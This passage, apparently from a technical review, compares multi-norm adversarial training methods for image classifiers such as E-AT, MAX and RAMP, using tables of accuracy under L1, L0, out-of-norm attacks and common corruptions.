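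Shirian and colleagues report that, on an undefended ResNet-18 with an L1 budget of 4, a single APGD run succeeded on 96.2% of 1,000 images and full AutoAttack on 98.5%. In a separate test on the same network, using five random starts instead of one raised APGD's success rate from 95.6% to 98.1%. A single run can therefore miss a few percent of the vulnerable images. Croce and Hein used two versions of APGD on adversarially trained networks, so these figures can't be used to correct their scores directly.

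APGD was also not the strongest L1 attack on every network. On the MSD network, with a budget of 4, a single APGD run succeeded on 12.1% of the correctly classified images, and SLIDE, the L1 attack from 2019, on 12.8%. On an L∞-robust XCiT-S for ImageNet, with a budget of 20, APGD succeeded on 20.8% and SLIDE on 6.0%. Evaluating defences with only one attack can therefore favour some over others.

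The uncertainty is larger for ImageNet. Scionis and colleagues compared accuracies on it at an L1 radius of 40, far below the 255 used for E-AT and RAMP. L1 is the weakest norm for most of the fine-tuned ImageNet networks, so any overestimate of L1 accuracy would inflate union accuracy by almost as much.

### Attacks outside the three norms

Attacking with only one norm per batch saves compute, but the resulting network could do well against all three norms and still be more vulnerable to other changes. Croce and Hein tested for this with eight other attacks on WideResNet-28-10s that they had trained on CIFAR-10. Three of the attacks changed only part of the image: up to 18 pixels anywhere, a 5×5 patch, or a one-pixel frame. The other five were fog, snow, a striped pattern called Gabor noise, elastic distortion and JPEG compression, each with its settings optimised to cause errors.

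The next table shows average accuracy over the eight attacks and the share of 1,000 images still classified correctly under all of them. The last column covers common corruptions, such as blur, noise and weather effects, which involve no attacker. "Perceptual" is the perceptually trained ResNet-50 from Laidlaw and colleagues.

| Training | No attack | Average, eight attacks | Union, eight attacks | Common corruptions |
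|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4 | 12.2 | 0.0 | 71.6 |
| L∞ only | 81.9 | 30.5 | 2.0 | 72.6 |
| L2 only | 87.8 | 29.6 | 4.5 | 79.2 |
| L1 only | 83.5 | 34.9 | 8.6 | 75.0 |
| Perceptual | 82.6 | 33.9 | 8.0 | 76.9 |
| AVG | 82.0 | 38.0 | 10.9 | 73.6 |
| MSD | 81.0 | 38.7 | 12.9 | 71.7 |
| SAT | 80.5 | 38.9 | 13.8 | 72.0 |
| MAX | 80.1 | 39.7 | 15.3 | 71.3 |
| E-AT | 79.1 | 40.4 | 15.9 | 71.3 |

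These results show no sign of a hidden drawback. E-AT has the highest average and union accuracy, and SAT has higher union accuracy than AVG and MSD. E-AT leads MAX by only six images, which is well within the sampling error. All the multi-norm networks withstand the eight attacks more often than the perceptually trained one, even though perceptual training was meant to protect against unfamiliar attacks. Even the best network fails at least one attack on 84% of the images.

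Jiang and Singh ran a similar test in 2024 with six attacks, leaving out the patch and the frame. They trained their own E-AT and MAX networks for comparison.

| Training | WideResNet-28-10: union, six attacks | WideResNet-28-10: common corruptions | ResNet-18: union, six attacks | ResNet-18: common corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ only | 19.1 | 73.4 | – | – |
| E-AT | 21.9 | 71.5 | 18.8 | 73.8 |
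| MAX | 24.4 | 71.0 | 20.6 | 75.1 |
| RAMP | 26.1 | 75.5 | 25.9 | 74.3 |

These union accuracies are higher than those from 2022 mainly because the test was easier. Besides dropping two attacks, Jiang and Singh halved the number of pixels an attacker could change, from 18 to nine, and halved the strength of the JPEG attack. E-AT's accuracy on the WideResNet rose from 39.5% to 58.5% against the pixel attack and from 38.7% to 60.3% against JPEG. Against snow, Gabor noise and elastic distortion, which had the same strength in both papers, its accuracy changed by three points at most. The L∞ network shows how much the settings matter, since its union accuracy went from 2.0% to 19.1%. (The papers list fog strengths of 128 and 12, but E-AT's accuracy against fog is almost the same in both, so the 12 may be a misprint.)

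In the 2024 test, MAX is 2.5 points ahead of E-AT on the WideResNet and 1.8 ahead on the ResNet-18, but in the 2022 test E-AT was slightly ahead. Together, the two tests don't show that E-AT's use of less training compute consistently helps or hurts. RAMP's lead over E-AT is larger, at 4.2 and 7.1 points respectively. On the ResNet-18, much of that lead seems to come from snow, the attack that lowers the E-AT network's accuracy the most. RAMP has 40.5% accuracy against snow and E-AT 30.8%.

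Scionis and colleagues also tested L0 attacks, which limit only how many values change. They scored each of 20 CIFAR-10 networks by its accuracy over a range of limits, relative to the best result any of the networks achieved on each image. The multi-norm network from Maini and colleagues came second with 64.6%, behind a network trained specifically against L0 attacks. A network trained against L1 attacks came third with 63.4%, while no network trained against L∞ attacks alone scored above 41.2%. Training on L1 attacks probably accounts for much of this protection, because they also tend to concentrate their changes on relatively few values.

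The methods rank differently on common corruptions. In the 2022 test, the E-AT network was no more accurate on corrupted images than the ordinary one, and the L2-only network was about eight points better than both. Most of the gap between E-AT and L2 training comes from E-AT's lower accuracy on clean images, since both kept about 90% of their clean accuracy on corrupted images. The ordinary network kept 76%. RAMP beat E-AT by four points on corrupted images with the WideResNet but by only half a point with the ResNet-18, where MAX did best. In Jiang and Singh's test, a network that Diffenderfer and colleagues had designed for common corruptions reached 91.1% on them but classified no image correctly under all six attacks.
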